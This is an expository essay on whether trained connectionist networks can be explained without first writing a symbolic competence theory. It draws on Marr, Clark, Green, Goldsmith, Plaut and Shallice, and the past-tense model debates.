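# Can a trained neural network be explained at a higher level without first writing a symbolic competence theory?

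## What is a competence theory, and what does it mean to do without one?

In cognitive science, a competence theory is an abstract account of how a task can be solved. It is more than a list of right answers but less than a complete step-by-step procedure. The standard example is a grammar of English, which specifies which strings of words are sentences and how their parts fit together, but not what happens in a speaker's head from moment to moment. Researchers in the classical tradition, who treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, wanted such a theory first and then looked for a program to carry it out.

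Artificial neural networks do not have to follow that order. A network can learn a task from examples before anybody has a theory of the task, so its builders may not understand how the working device does it. The philosopher Andy Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, treated this as a problem about how a competence theory relates to the actual processing. Classical work expects the two to match. In connectionism, as people then called the neural network approach, they do not, and in Clark's view nobody had yet properly specified how they differ.

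### What a network's builders know when training ends

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that often lies between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. The influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is a product:

influence = activation of *i* × weight from *i* to *u*

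A unit adds up the influences that reach it and turns the sum into its activation. In the simplest case, it comes on if the sum exceeds a fixed threshold and otherwise stays off. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* has input units for features of animals, such as hooves or fangs, and output units for kinds of animal, such as horse or pig. With 100 units in each layer and every input joined to every output, the network has 10,000 weights.

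Nobody sets these by hand. The builders show the network an example, compare its output with the output they want, and let a rule correct the weights. One such rule, the delta rule, is short:

change of weight = learning rate × (desired activation of *u* − actual activation of *u*) × activation of *i*

Suppose the "horse" unit should reach 1 but reaches only 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.1. A weight from a fully active input then rises by 0.06, and a weight from an inactive input doesn't change. Over many passes through the examples, the rule produces weights that get all of them right, if such weights exist.

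A network whose inputs connect straight to its output unit cannot compute some functions. One is the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (logicians call this function "exclusive or"). Suppose the two inputs have weights *v* and *w*, and the output comes on when its total input exceeds a threshold *t*. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative. Either input alone must turn it on, so *v* and *w* each exceed *t*. But then *v* + *w* also exceeds *t*, so the output comes on for 1 + 1, when it should be off. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limit in 1969, and connectionists lost much of their funding for over a decade.

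A hidden layer, a set of units between input and output, solves this problem. The delta rule can't train hidden units because the examples contain no desired values for them. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error at the output and adjusts the weights leading into it accordingly. The builders choose the desired outputs but leave it to training to determine what the hidden units represent.

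Two networks can compute the same function while their hidden layers carry different information. For example, two small networks, each with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, can both compute exclusive or. In the first, which I will call the counting network, one hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, and the other comes on only when both are. The output comes on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. In the second, the comparing network, one hidden unit comes on when only the left input is on, the other comes on when only the right input is on, and either one turns on the output. If the inputs are added as binary digits, the counting network's hidden units distinguish 0 + 0 from 1 + 1, so another output unit could compute the carry digit from them. The comparing network's hidden units are both off in both cases, so the carry digit can't be recovered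 from them.

Anyone can work out by hand what a network with six weights and three thresholds does. With 10,000 weights, all the numbers are still available, but they can't be interpreted so easily. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe the weights as a network's only form of memory, so whatever the network has learned must be in them. But a printout of the weights need not tell anyone what that is. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, complain that connectionist work often got no further than saying that changes in the weights had produced the outcome, which they call a bland non-explanation.

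### Competence and performance

The word "competence" comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky (1965) said that linguistic theory is about an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions or slips of the tongue. Competence is this person's knowledge of the language. It is only one of the factors that shape performance, which is how people actually use their language.

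English grammar permits the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped," which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Most readers still get lost in it. Under Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, the grammar correctly permits the sentence, and readers struggle because of limits on memory.

When a competence theory makes a wrong prediction, its defender can always blame a performance factor, and Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, conclude that such theories cannot be refuted in the usual way. They point to simulations of a learning task in which people asked about a virtual patient's symptoms, made a diagnosis and then heard whether it was right. The simulations used three very different models: one calculated probabilities, another learned associations between symptoms and diseases,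 and the last tested hypotheses. Each reproduced the main effects once the modellers had added suitable performance factors, such as a bias towards confirming evidence or a memory that fades, so behaviour alone could not show which theory was right. Likewise, a theory that fits a network's answers may still be wrong about how the network reaches them.

### Marr's cash register

David Marr (1982), who studied vision, used a supermarket cash register to introduce the field's best-known scheme for sorting explanations.

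At the top level, the questions are what the device does and why. The device adds, which means it takes a pair of numbers to a single number. However we write the numbers, their order and grouping don't affect the result, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that takes it back to zero. The device adds because these properties match what we expect when shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether we sort them into two piles and pay for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition. Taken literally, they also allow other operations, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Still, the argument clearly aims to derive the function from the needs of the task.

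The middle level describes how the computation is done, which includes a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each system makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary. Cash registers usually work with Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying.

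The bottom level is the machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses machine made entirely of wooden toy parts.

Marr placed Chomsky's grammar at the top level. The grammar specifies how an English sentence should break down into parts, but not how anyone finds that breakdown. Because Chomsky stated it in terms of transformations, which look like steps in a program, some readers took it for a program and objected that nobody could run it on a computer. Marr replied that writing the grammar and finding an algorithm for it are different jobs, and that both are necessary.

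Marr's three levels may be too few. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) argues that the scheme combines two separate changes of view. One is a change of grain, from large components to the smaller ones inside them. The other is a change from what a part does in its surroundings to what it is by itself. For example, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above a carburettor's fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. How many times the grain changes is a fact about the particular system, and it can change many times, as when a program runs on a simulated machine that runs on a real one. McClamrock therefore treats Marr's levels as three kinds of question that we can ask at any grain. I think this reading is better for a trained network, because nobody knows beforehand how many levels of description lie between the weights and the task.

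### One theory, several algorithms

Addition also shows where a competence theory fits in. Here are four ways to work out 37 + 48.

| Method | Steps | Information the method draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Counting on | Start at 37 and go up by one, 48 times | The order of the whole numbers |
| Columns from the right | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | Sums of single digits; ten units make one ten |
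| Tens first | 30 + 40 = 70; 7 + 8 = 15; 70 + 15 = 85 | Sums of single digits; ten units make one ten |
| Stored answers | Find the entry for 37 and 48 | Each answer separately |

A theory that specifies only the function puts all four methods in one class, at least for sums that the stored list includes. A theory that specifies the exact algorithm puts each method in its own class. A theory based on place value falls between these two. It describes addition as splitting numbers into units, tens and hundreds and combining them using sums of single digits. It covers both the column method and the tens-first method but excludes the other two.

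This middle grouping is useful because the methods in it go wrong in the same way. A pupil who believes that 7 + 8 is 14 will get 37 + 48 wrong by either of the place-value methods, and 127 + 8 as well. If a pupil instead recalls a stored answer for each sum, a fault in one answer spoils only that sum. A pupil who counts on takes longer as the number to be added gets larger, whatever its digits. One can predict all this without knowing which end of the number the pupil starts from.

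This kind of theory fits Clark's definition of a competence model, which describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. The model can specify far more than the function, in great detail, but it doesn't specify a particular algorithm. It is meant to pick out what Clark calls an equivalence class of algorithms, a set of algorithms that count as the same because they share properties that matter to psychology. The place-value theory does this for two rows of the table.

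Christopher Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, had already called this region level 1.5 because it lies between Marr's top level and the algorithm below it. A description at level 1.5 identifies the information a process draws on, which the right-hand column of the table lists. The two exclusive-or networks differ at this level too, because one draws on how many inputs are on and the other on which input is the only one on.

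The name "level 1.5" makes the line between it and Marr's top level look sharper than it is. Marr's own summary of the top level includes the logic of the strategy for carrying out the computation, so that level already covers more than the function. The distinction between function and strategy matters for a trained network because someone can know the network's function or its weights without knowing its strategy.

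### Theory first, or training first

Marr defended starting at the top level by comparing perception to bird flight. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons, he wrote, is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, whose shape makes sense only once we understand aerodynamics. McClamrock makes the same point about the heart. Someone who thought its function was to make noise would measure the resonance of its chambers and miss the pumping. A complex system has too much low-level detail to sort through without some idea of what the system is for.

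Marr saw a warning in the early history of artificial intelligence, when researchers treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. Often the only way to find out whether such a program would handle a new case was to run it.

Classical cognitive science works from theory to algorithm to machinery. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark describes the search for a "symbolic competence theory" as both the starting point and the explanatory core of this older approach, and he thinks connectionism exposed illegitimate assumptions in it. Green (1994), reviewing a later book by Clark, describes the alternative. The modeller starts with the surface facts of the task, assumes no underlying principles, and trains a network to reproduce those facts. Only then does the modeller use statistical tools to find principles that describe what the network does.

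For example, Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network in 1986 that learned to form the past tense of English verbs. French and Thomas explain that it was meant to show that a system could behave as if it followed the rule "add -ed" without containing the rule anywhere. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, was developed in the same period using the same approach.

Green objects that only someone already convinced of connectionism would assume in advance that the bottom level of the mind is a connectionist network. This is a fair objection to a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't apply to explaining a network itself, because then nobody has to assume what the bottom level is. Explaining the mind and explaining a network are easy to confuse because Clark and his contemporaries mostly wanted to explain the mind and built networks as models of it.

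Someone who trains a network before forming a theory still chooses the examples, the coding of the inputs and the measure of error. These choices only partly fix Marr's "what", the function being computed, because any number of functions can agree on a finite set of examples and differ outside it. For example, the training set does not determine whether a network trained on sums up to 99 will add 250 and 250 correctly. As Marr complained of early programs, one has to run the network to find out. A theory found after training may therefore have to establish what function the network computes, as well as the algorithm it uses.

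### Three things the question can mean

Explaining a network "without first writing a symbolic competence theory" can mean three different things, and much of the argument since 1990 has come from people who treated them as the same.

In one sense, doing without a competence theory just means writing the theory after training instead of before it. The theory may still be as symbolic as any grammar. For example, a researcher could train a past-tense network, study it, and then write down the rule "add -ed" with a list of exceptions. If this worked, it would show only that the classical tradition was wrong about the order of work.

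Another concerns format. A symbolic theory uses discrete symbols and rules that operate on their form, such as the rule for inferring "*p*" from "*p* and *q*", whatever *p* and *q* are about. A theory can do without these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a network will probably still answer "donkey" to a faulty set of features if that set is closer to the donkey pattern than to any other. An explanation in terms of closeness needs no rule about donkeys. The older tradition also has room for such theories. Marr praised an analysis of shape from shading that rests on a differential equation, and Cooper and Peebles count probability theory and graph theory, alongside logic, among the possible languages for a top-level theory. One could write a theory of this sort as easily before training as after it, so format and timing are independent.

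The last sense concerns location, meaning whether the network contains the theory or merely fits it. According to Clark, classical work expects the processing to depend on knowledge of the competence theory. That knowledge may be explicit, as when a program stores rules and consults them, or tacit, when no rule is written down but the system's causal structure divides up as the theory does. To do without the theory in this sense is to hold that it describes the network's behaviour but that nothing inside the network corresponds to its parts, much as the gas laws describe a bottle of air although no single molecule has a temperature. The "Newtonian" account of networks, which Clark attributes to the connectionist Paul Smolensky, is roughly this view. On the "rogue" account, which Clark sets against it, one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the theory.

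The exclusive-or networks show that location is a separate matter from the other two. "At least one input is on, and not both" is a symbolic theory that can be written down after training, and it is true of both networks. If the hidden unit for "both" is removed from the counting network, the network gets 1 + 1 wrong but still gets the other three answers right, as one would expect from the theory. No unit in the comparing network plays that role. If either of its hidden units is removed, it still gets 1 + 1 right but gets either 1 + 0 or 0 + 1 wrong.

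## Is a network that merely works an explanation of anything?

The two exclusive-or networks are small enough that anyone can say how they get their answers, but even the people who build larger networks may be unable to explain them. The psychologist Christopher Green couldn't explain how his own network, LOGINET2, got its answers. In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001), he describes training it on 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as the step from "if *p* then *q*" to "not *p*, or *q*". It then carried out the other 20% correctly without further training.

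Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's LT, an early symbolic program for logical deduction, also turns conditionals into disjunctions. Green says one can point to the part of LT that replaces the "if ... then" sign with the sign for "or" and adds a "not" in front of *p*. He could find no such part in LOGINET2. The network's input and output units are easy to read because they encode whole formulas, but in his view nobody can describe the hidden layer between them in logical terms. In LOGINET2, the process that turns conditionals into disjunctions also carries out all the other transformations.

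The objection to such a network is that it is only a working toy. Its builder can show that it gives the right answers, but he already knew those answers and had to supply most of them in training. A classical modeller starts with a competence theory, so a working program is evidence for that theory. The success of LOGINET2 isn't evidence for any theory of inference until somebody states one. In his review of Clark, Green reports the charge, made by many critics, that even a network that simulated all human behaviour would be of limited use as an explanation of it.

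### Why right answers show so little

Very different models can fit the same behaviour, as the simulations of medical diagnosis showed. Green concludes that a network's fit to the data gives no reason to think there is anything cognitive about how the network reaches its answers. The same holds for every kind of model.

A more specific difficulty is that networks can fit anything. Oliphant, in *Connectionism, Psychology and Science*, points out that one can build any computer from just two elements, OR and NOT, and that both are simple network units. So for any function one can specify, some network computes it.

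A network can be built to reproduce any finite table in which the inputs and the output are either on or off. It has one hidden unit for each row where the output should be on. That unit has a weight of +1 from every input that is on in the row and −1 from every input that is off. Its threshold is 0.5 below the number of inputs that are on, so it comes on for that row and no other. Any hidden unit that comes on turns on the output. For exclusive or, this method produces the comparing network, whose two hidden units respond to 1 + 0 and 0 + 1. A table with ten inputs has 1,024 rows, so its network needs at most 1,024 hidden units.

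A large network built this way is a list of stored answers. It matches the table perfectly but uses nothing that the rows have in common, so it has no strategy to find. Matching the table is therefore very weak evidence that a network has a strategy.

Oliphant concludes that a successful simulation is never informative, because a suitable network always exists. In his view, if an attempt fails, the researcher hasn't tried hard enough or isn't ingenious enough. He uses the term "Micawbering" for building networks that simulate some behaviour, with no stated theory of the mind or the brain, and hoping that a theory will appear. The name comes from the Dickens character who is always waiting for something to turn up.

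He also rejects a common defence of computer models, that a theory must be clear and consistent if somebody has turned it into a working program. His students often write programs to test whether a number is odd or even, and at some stage many of these programs print both answers for the same number. Running a program doesn't clear up vague terms either. In Kenneth Colby's simulation of paranoia, the term "frustration" became a variable called FRUS, which was just as vague. Labels on a network's input and output units can hide the same vagueness.

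Much of this is right, but a network's success can still be informative. Even if some network can compute a function, a network of a particular size and layout may not learn it from a particular set of examples. For instance, no network without a hidden layer can learn exclusive or. Oliphant's point also leaves open what a trained network will do with new inputs. LOGINET2 got the 20% of transformations missing from its training right, which a list of stored answers could not do. This is some evidence that the network has a strategy that covers both the old cases and the new ones, but it doesn't show what the strategy is.

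### Networks as laboratory animals

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, accepts much of the objection. He argues that we should not think of networks as theories or as simulations of theories, but that they may help researchers develop theories. He seems right that a network trained without a theory is neither a theory nor a simulation of one. It is a working system rather than a set of claims about how something works, and there was no theory for it to simulate.

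According to Green, McCloskey thinks networks can help in the way laboratory animals do. Researchers experiment on rats when experimenting on people would be impractical or unethical, and then generalize from the rats to people. A network has the further advantage that its exact structure is known from the start, unlike that of a rat or a person.

Green objects that nobody has shown that networks and people are alike in the relevant ways. Generalizing from rats to people makes sense because they have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history. He also denies that experiments on networks are experiments at all, because a network is a formal system and its results follow from its definition. Running the program is like asking a mathematician to solve a problem and then looking at her answer.

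The point about similarity is a good one if the aim is to learn about people, but it doesn't apply if the aim is to learn about the network. A researcher who damages a network to find out how that network works isn't generalizing to anything else. The point about mathematics is true but doesn't settle much. The weights of LOGINET2 determine all of its answers, yet Green, who had all the weights, still couldn't say how it did logic. People can be ignorant of mathematical facts, and they usually learn about a large network by experimenting on it.

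### Green's argument that most of a network is optional

Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, argues in four steps that a network could count as a theory, but only on an interpretation that many connectionists would not accept.

1. A scientific theory postulates things that nobody can observe directly, and each of them has a specific job in accounting for what people do observe.
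2. A connectionist model postulates units, connections and the rules that govern them.
3. The individual units and connections have no specific jobs, because the network's information is spread over all of them.
4. So most of the model is optional, and its success confirms very little about the process that it models.

Green supports the first step with Mendel's genetics. Mendel couldn't observe genes, but he could use them to predict the proportions in which traits would appear in later generations. Every gene in his theory was included to account for a particular trait. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's theory of memory is similar. It postulates a short-term store, which holds a few items for as long as a person rehearses them, and a long-term store with effectively unlimited room. In many experiments, researchers tried to block one store to see what the other did alone.

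In a theory like this, removing a part should cause a specific failure. Green's example is Robert Berwick's symbolic model of grammar, which contains a rule called ATTACH-NOUN. Without the rule, the model would not attach nouns to noun phrases, and its output would be ungrammatical. Green thinks there is probably no particular reason why a network contains, say, unit 123, and that the network would probably do just as well without it.

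He then imagines a network with 326 units that correctly predicts how people perform some task. He says it would be ridiculous to conclude that exactly 326 units govern the task in people, since 325 or 327, or even 300 or 350, might have done just as well. A connectionist could reply that the number was never part of the theory, which says only that some network of this general sort is responsible. Green thinks this claim is too weak to have much scientific value. He appeals to Karl Popper's view that scientists should make bold conjectures that a test could refute, and a claim about networks in general is hard to refute.

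Green's other example is a historian who wants to understand revolutions. The historian trains a network whose inputs encode conditions such as the state of the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas of the time. Its outputs include revolution, an uprising that ends in superficial concessions, and one that the government puts down by force. The network has exactly 72 hidden units, which the historian describes as a distributed representation of the political situation. It gets its cases right, and can even reproduce the order of events over several years. But the historian has not learned that 72 of anything were involved in the French Revolution. Green says the historian might be able to argue that the network explains revolutions if the hidden units corresponded to leaders or parties, but they don't, so he can only repeat that the representation is distributed.

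Green suspects that this flexibility explains some of connectionism's success. A model with many adjustable parts can fit data that a more constrained symbolic model cannot, even if its account of the mind is no better. He treats whether the mind must be symbolic as a separate question.

### Could the units be neurons?

The interpretation Green would accept is that the units are neurons. Each unit would then stand for something real, and nobody would expect a single neuron to have a meaning. This interpretation is natural because people often recommended networks for their resemblance to the brain. *Connectionism Reconsidered* cites six books in which philosophers did so.

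Network units do not resemble neurons very closely. Green cites Francis Crick and C. Asanuma, who listed five properties that units typically have but neurons rarely or never do, and two that neurons have but units rarely do. For example, a unit usually excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, but few neurons in the mammalian brain do both. Green says connectionists who want their networks to be theories of the brain should use only units and rules that behave as neurons are known to behave.

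Connectionists could reply that a unit stands for a group of neurons. Green answers that this would help symbolic theorists equally, because a few neurons can also be wired to compute the functions of symbolic logic. Jonathan Opie defends networks as idealizations, like the frictionless surfaces of physics. Green doesn't object to idealization itself, but he wants connectionists to say which properties of the network are supposed to be real, and eventually to put back what they have left out.

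These are reasonable demands on a theory of the brain. But Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, denies that connectionists have to offer one. He places their explanations at Marr's middle level, which concerns representations and algorithms, and he thinks this kind of computation would be worth studying even if it were completely artificial. If he is right, Green's argument can't rely on the comparison to neurons and depends instead on whether units are what a connectionist theory postulates.

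### A group of units can have a job when no single unit does

Some networks do have units with specific jobs. Goldsmith mentions "localist" models, whose parts match the parts of the theory fairly closely, and the counting network is a tiny example. But Green's main target is distributed networks, and he is often right that losing a single unit from one of these would make little difference.

Parts of the network may still have functions. Suppose that in the counting network the hidden unit for "at least one" has a weight of +1 to the output, the hidden unit for "both" has a weight of −1, and the output turns on when its total input exceeds 0.5. Replacing the unit for "both" with ten copies, each with a weight of −0.1, doesn't change the network's answers. Removing one copy raises the total for 1 + 1 from 0 to 0.1, so the output correctly stays off. Removing five also leaves it off, but removing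 six raises the total to 0.6, and the network gets 1 + 1 wrong.

Green's answer to why unit 123 is there would be correct for each copy taken singly. The number of copies is also optional, since twelve would work as well as ten. But together the ten copies detect that both inputs are on, and without them the network fails exactly as one would predict. So Green's test for whether something has a function is a good one, but he applies it only to single units.

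Goldsmith's main reply is that units were never the theoretical terms of connectionism. He says that scientists, not models, put forward theories. A modelling project produces an article in which researchers state and argue for their ideas, and the network is a tool that helped them develop and test those ideas. The terms of their theory describe what the network as a whole does, such as the stable states it settles into or the path it takes to reach them.

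We have a further reason to reject the premise when we want to explain the network itself. Green compares units to genes and memory stores, which scientists postulate because nobody can observe them. But nobody has to postulate the units of LOGINET2, because anyone with the program can print their activations. The units here are part of the data, and the theoretical terms are whatever a researcher introduces to make sense of those data. Green's argument gives no reason to think there can't be such terms.

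### What a theory built on networks can claim

If the theory isn't in the units, connectionists still have to state the theory. Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, distinguishes two ways of using networks. Researchers can use a network to implement an existing theory, which makes the network a kind of statistical tool for analysing complex data. Or they can treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. Seidenberg thinks only the second use contributes to theories that explain behaviour as well as describe it.

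Goldsmith explains the distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. In Seidenberg's usage, researchers develop a descriptive theory around experimental data, and the theory organizes the phenomena and makes new predictions about them. An explanatory theory derives the phenomena from facts about the particular task and a few concepts that scientists have independent reasons to accept. This partly answers Green's suspicion about adjustable parts, because researchers can't freely adjust a principle for one task if they also rely on it for others.

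Very general principles could still amount to the weak claim about "some network" that Green dismisses, depending on what follows from them. Goldsmith's example is a model of reading aloud that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published in 1989. English spelling is only partly regular, so "mint" rhymes with "hint" but "pint" doesn't. Traditional theories use two processes, roughly one that applies rules and one that looks up whole words. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that a single process handles regular words, irregular words and made-up words such as "mave", and that the reader has no explicit list of words. They also made more specific claims, including one about the importance of parts of words such as "-int", and one linking the effects of how common a word is and how consistently its spelling matches its sound.

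These claims could turn out to be false of human readers, which is what Green wants from a theory, and none of them refers to the number of units. Goldsmith adds that Seidenberg and McClelland stated some of their claims before they built the model and developed others while modelling. They therefore began with general principles but not a complete theory of reading.

### Deep dyslexia as a test case

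Goldsmith's best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. People with this disorder make both semantic errors, such as reading "cot" as "bed", and visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". This combination is puzzling because the first kind looks like a problem with meanings and the second like a problem with letters. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice built a network in 1991 to explain it.

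In 1993 David Plaut and Shallice investigated which features of that simulation mattered. Goldsmith says that modellers in such work treat the network as an experimental subject. Plaut and Shallice varied:

- how they defined the task of reading by way of meaning;
- the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the connections between them;
- the training procedure;
- the procedure for evaluating the trained network, both intact and after damage.

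Connectionists generally damage a network by doing something like setting some of its weights to 0 after training. Plaut later wrote, in a summary that Goldsmith quotes, that the pattern of errors was surprisingly insensitive to all the details that varied between versions of the network. The errors seemed to depend on a property that every version shared, which was that the units had learned to interact so that the patterns of activity for familiar word meanings were stable attractors.

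An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in. The set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction. To see how attractors can produce both kinds of error, suppose that a meaning is a single number, with "cat" at 0.2, "cot" at 0.6 and "bed" at 0.8. When the network receives a word, its first layers produce a rough starting number, which then moves half the remaining distance to the nearest meaning at each step. For "cat", the number might start at 0.35 and then go to 0.275, 0.2375 and so on towards 0.2.

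"Cat" and "cot" are spelled similarly, so they activate many of the same input units and tend to produce similar starting numbers, although they mean very different things. Suppose damage to the early layers adds 0.2 to every starting number.

| Word shown | Start before damage | Word reached | Start after damage | Word reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.35 | cat | 0.55 | cot (visual error) |
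| cot | 0.55 | cot | 0.75 | bed (semantic error) |
| bed | 0.80 | bed | 1.00 | bed |

One fault causes both kinds of error. Without attractors, the damaged network would stop at 0.55 or 0.75, neither of which is the meaning of a word. The attractors move it to the nearest meaning, so it produces a complete but wrong word. In a real network, a meaning is a pattern over many semantic features instead of one number, and training creates the attractors, but the reasoning is the same.

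This explanation avoids Green's argument while accepting that much of a network is optional. As Green would expect, Plaut and Shallice could change the number of units and the network still made the errors. Green took this freedom as a sign that the model has little content, but Plaut and Shallice used it to find out which of the model's properties matter. An attractor also has the kind of specific job that Green asks for, since it explains why the wrong answers are whole words. It belongs to many units at once, so looking at unit 123 alone would not reveal it.

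Even if every version of the network had attractors, the errors common to all the versions may have come from something else the versions shared. Goldsmith notes that Plaut and Shallice identified four properties behind the network's success: attractors, distributed representations of spelling and meaning, learning by gradual reduction of error, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. Finding out what each property contributes requires comparing networks with and without it.

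The idea of attractors also did not come entirely from studying trained networks. Hinton and Shallice had already called their 1991 paper *Lesioning an Attractor Network*. The later work added evidence that the attractors mattered more than the details around them. Whether attractors explain the errors of human patients is a separate question, and Green's point about similarity still applies to it.

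So the premise that fails is that units and connections are the theoretical terms. The objection to networks that merely work still stands, and the two sides disagree about it less than their tone suggests. Green grants that a simulation increases our knowledge, and deserves consideration as a theory, once somebody can interpret its internal activity. Goldsmith never claims that getting the answers right is enough, and he admits that researchers don't yet understand the principles of these networks well and should do much more to analyse them.

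Green's historian could therefore do more than repeat that his representation is distributed. He could train new versions of his network with 60 or 90 hidden units, damage them, and see which mistakes they all make. Suppose they all confuse uprisings that ended in concessions with uprisings the government put down, but never confuse either with a revolution. If he could trace this to a pattern in the hidden layer, he would have a claim about how his networks sort political crises, and he could check in the archives whether the crises themselves divide the same way.

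## How does a symbolic theory relate to a network that was never given it?

If one short rule predicts most of a trained network's answers, the network may be running the rule as a program. It may instead be approximating the rule through a process with nothing rule-like in it, or the rule may be true of only one part of the network. People defended all three views around 1990. The network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained on English verbs is a good test case for them, because English has an obvious rule for the past tense and many common verbs that break it.

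### The past-tense network

Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight from every input to every output and no hidden layer. Its input represented a verb as overlapping groups of three sounds. For example, "came" gives the groups start-*k*-*ay*, *k*-*ay*-*m* and *ay*-*m*-end. Each unit responded to a combination of phonetic features in these groups, so verbs that sound alike turned on many of the same units.

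The two modellers used 506 verbs. They first trained the network for ten passes on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, such as "go" and "come". They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. Just after they added the new verbs, the network started putting the regular ending on irregular verbs it had previously got right. Children often do the same, saying "went", then for a while "goed", and then "went" again.

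The other 86 verbs were for testing. The network produced the correct past tense for about two-thirds of the 72 regular ones. For a few, including "jump", no answer was strong enough to count. Some of the other answers were strange, such as "squakt" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail".

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince emphasized these errors in a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). Someone who knows the rule can apply it to any verb, however odd it sounds, because the rule copies the verb and adds an ending, but the network had no copying step. They also objected to the groups of three sounds. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "algal" and "algalgal", which contain the same groups, so the network could not have distinguished them. It also could not distinguish "ring" from "wring", which sound the same but become "rang" and "wrung". And the errors on irregular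 verbs appeared when 410 mostly regular verbs were introduced at once, while the speech that children hear doesn't change so abruptly.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that Pinker and Prince made a much stronger case than their opponents. They described the network as estimating how strongly each verb ending correlates with each past-tense form, then giving a new verb the form that correlated best with its ending in training. They doubted that learning a language could consist only of estimating correlations.

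Later modellers removed several of the faults. *From Rote Learning to System Building* (Plunkett and Marchman, 1993) used a network with a hidden layer and added verbs gradually, and the network still regularized irregular verbs for a period. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) used a network that takes in a verb one sound at a time and produces its past tense the same way. This network got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right. But *Are We There Yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) tested several copies of this kind of network, trained from different random starting weights but otherwise identical. The copies disagreed about made-up verbs, and they matched people's judgements less well than a rule-based model did.

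So "membled" was a fault of one early design. The newer networks follow the regular rule almost perfectly, which makes it more important to know how the rule relates to the way they work.

### The theory as the network's program

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks starts from a symmetry in thought. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. One would expect this if thoughts consist of symbols that keep their meanings when they change places. If a thought is only a collection of active features, a mind could be able to think one of the two thoughts but not the other.

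They see four options for connectionists:

- deny that thoughts have this kind of structure;
- accept the structure but explain thinking by association;
- present networks as the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs;
- claim only that networks carry out some mental processes, such as statistical inference.

Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection in principle to treating the network as the machinery that implements a symbolic theory. They compare the brain to a VAX, a computer of the time, which runs ordinary programs even though at a low level it is also a network in which excitation spreads between threshold devices. On this view, the symbolic theory is the psychology. Biochemistry also describes how thinking is implemented, but nobody looks to it for a theory of reasoning.

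Fodor and Pylyshyn treat existing connectionist models as rival theories of thinking rather than as implementations of this sort, because connectionists usually say what their units represent. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the models fail as theories of thinking, but connectionists could fall back on the implementation view.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a classical machine must explicitly contain the structured symbols its program works on, but that the whole program can be wired in. On their account, a network without written rules would not refute the classical view, as many connectionists thought it would. To fit that view, a past-tense network would need some state that stands for the verb, another that stands for the ending, and a process that joins them whatever the verb is.

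The 1986 network has no such states. It uses the whole input to compute each feature of the output separately, including the features that "mail" and "mailed" share. A program that copied the verb could put the wrong ending on "mail", but it could not change the verb itself and produce "membled", as the network did. The 2018 network might be different. Its near-perfect scores are consistent with copying the verb, but also with a very good approximation of copying.

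Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks are implementations but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. One can specify a program without mentioning the machine that runs it, but the machine may still affect what the program does. Chater and Oaksford say that even Fodor and Pylyshyn find it absurd to claim that the machine has no effect.

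Chater and Oaksford use speed as an example of how facts about the machinery can rule out an algorithm. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes less than a second has time for only about 100 steps in sequence. One correct way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first. For 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 this would take a million steps, but most people can do that sum in under a second, so they can't be using this method. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that the firing of a neuron may not be the right step to count. Chater and Oaksford answer that a limit ten or a hundred times higher would still rule out many algorithms.

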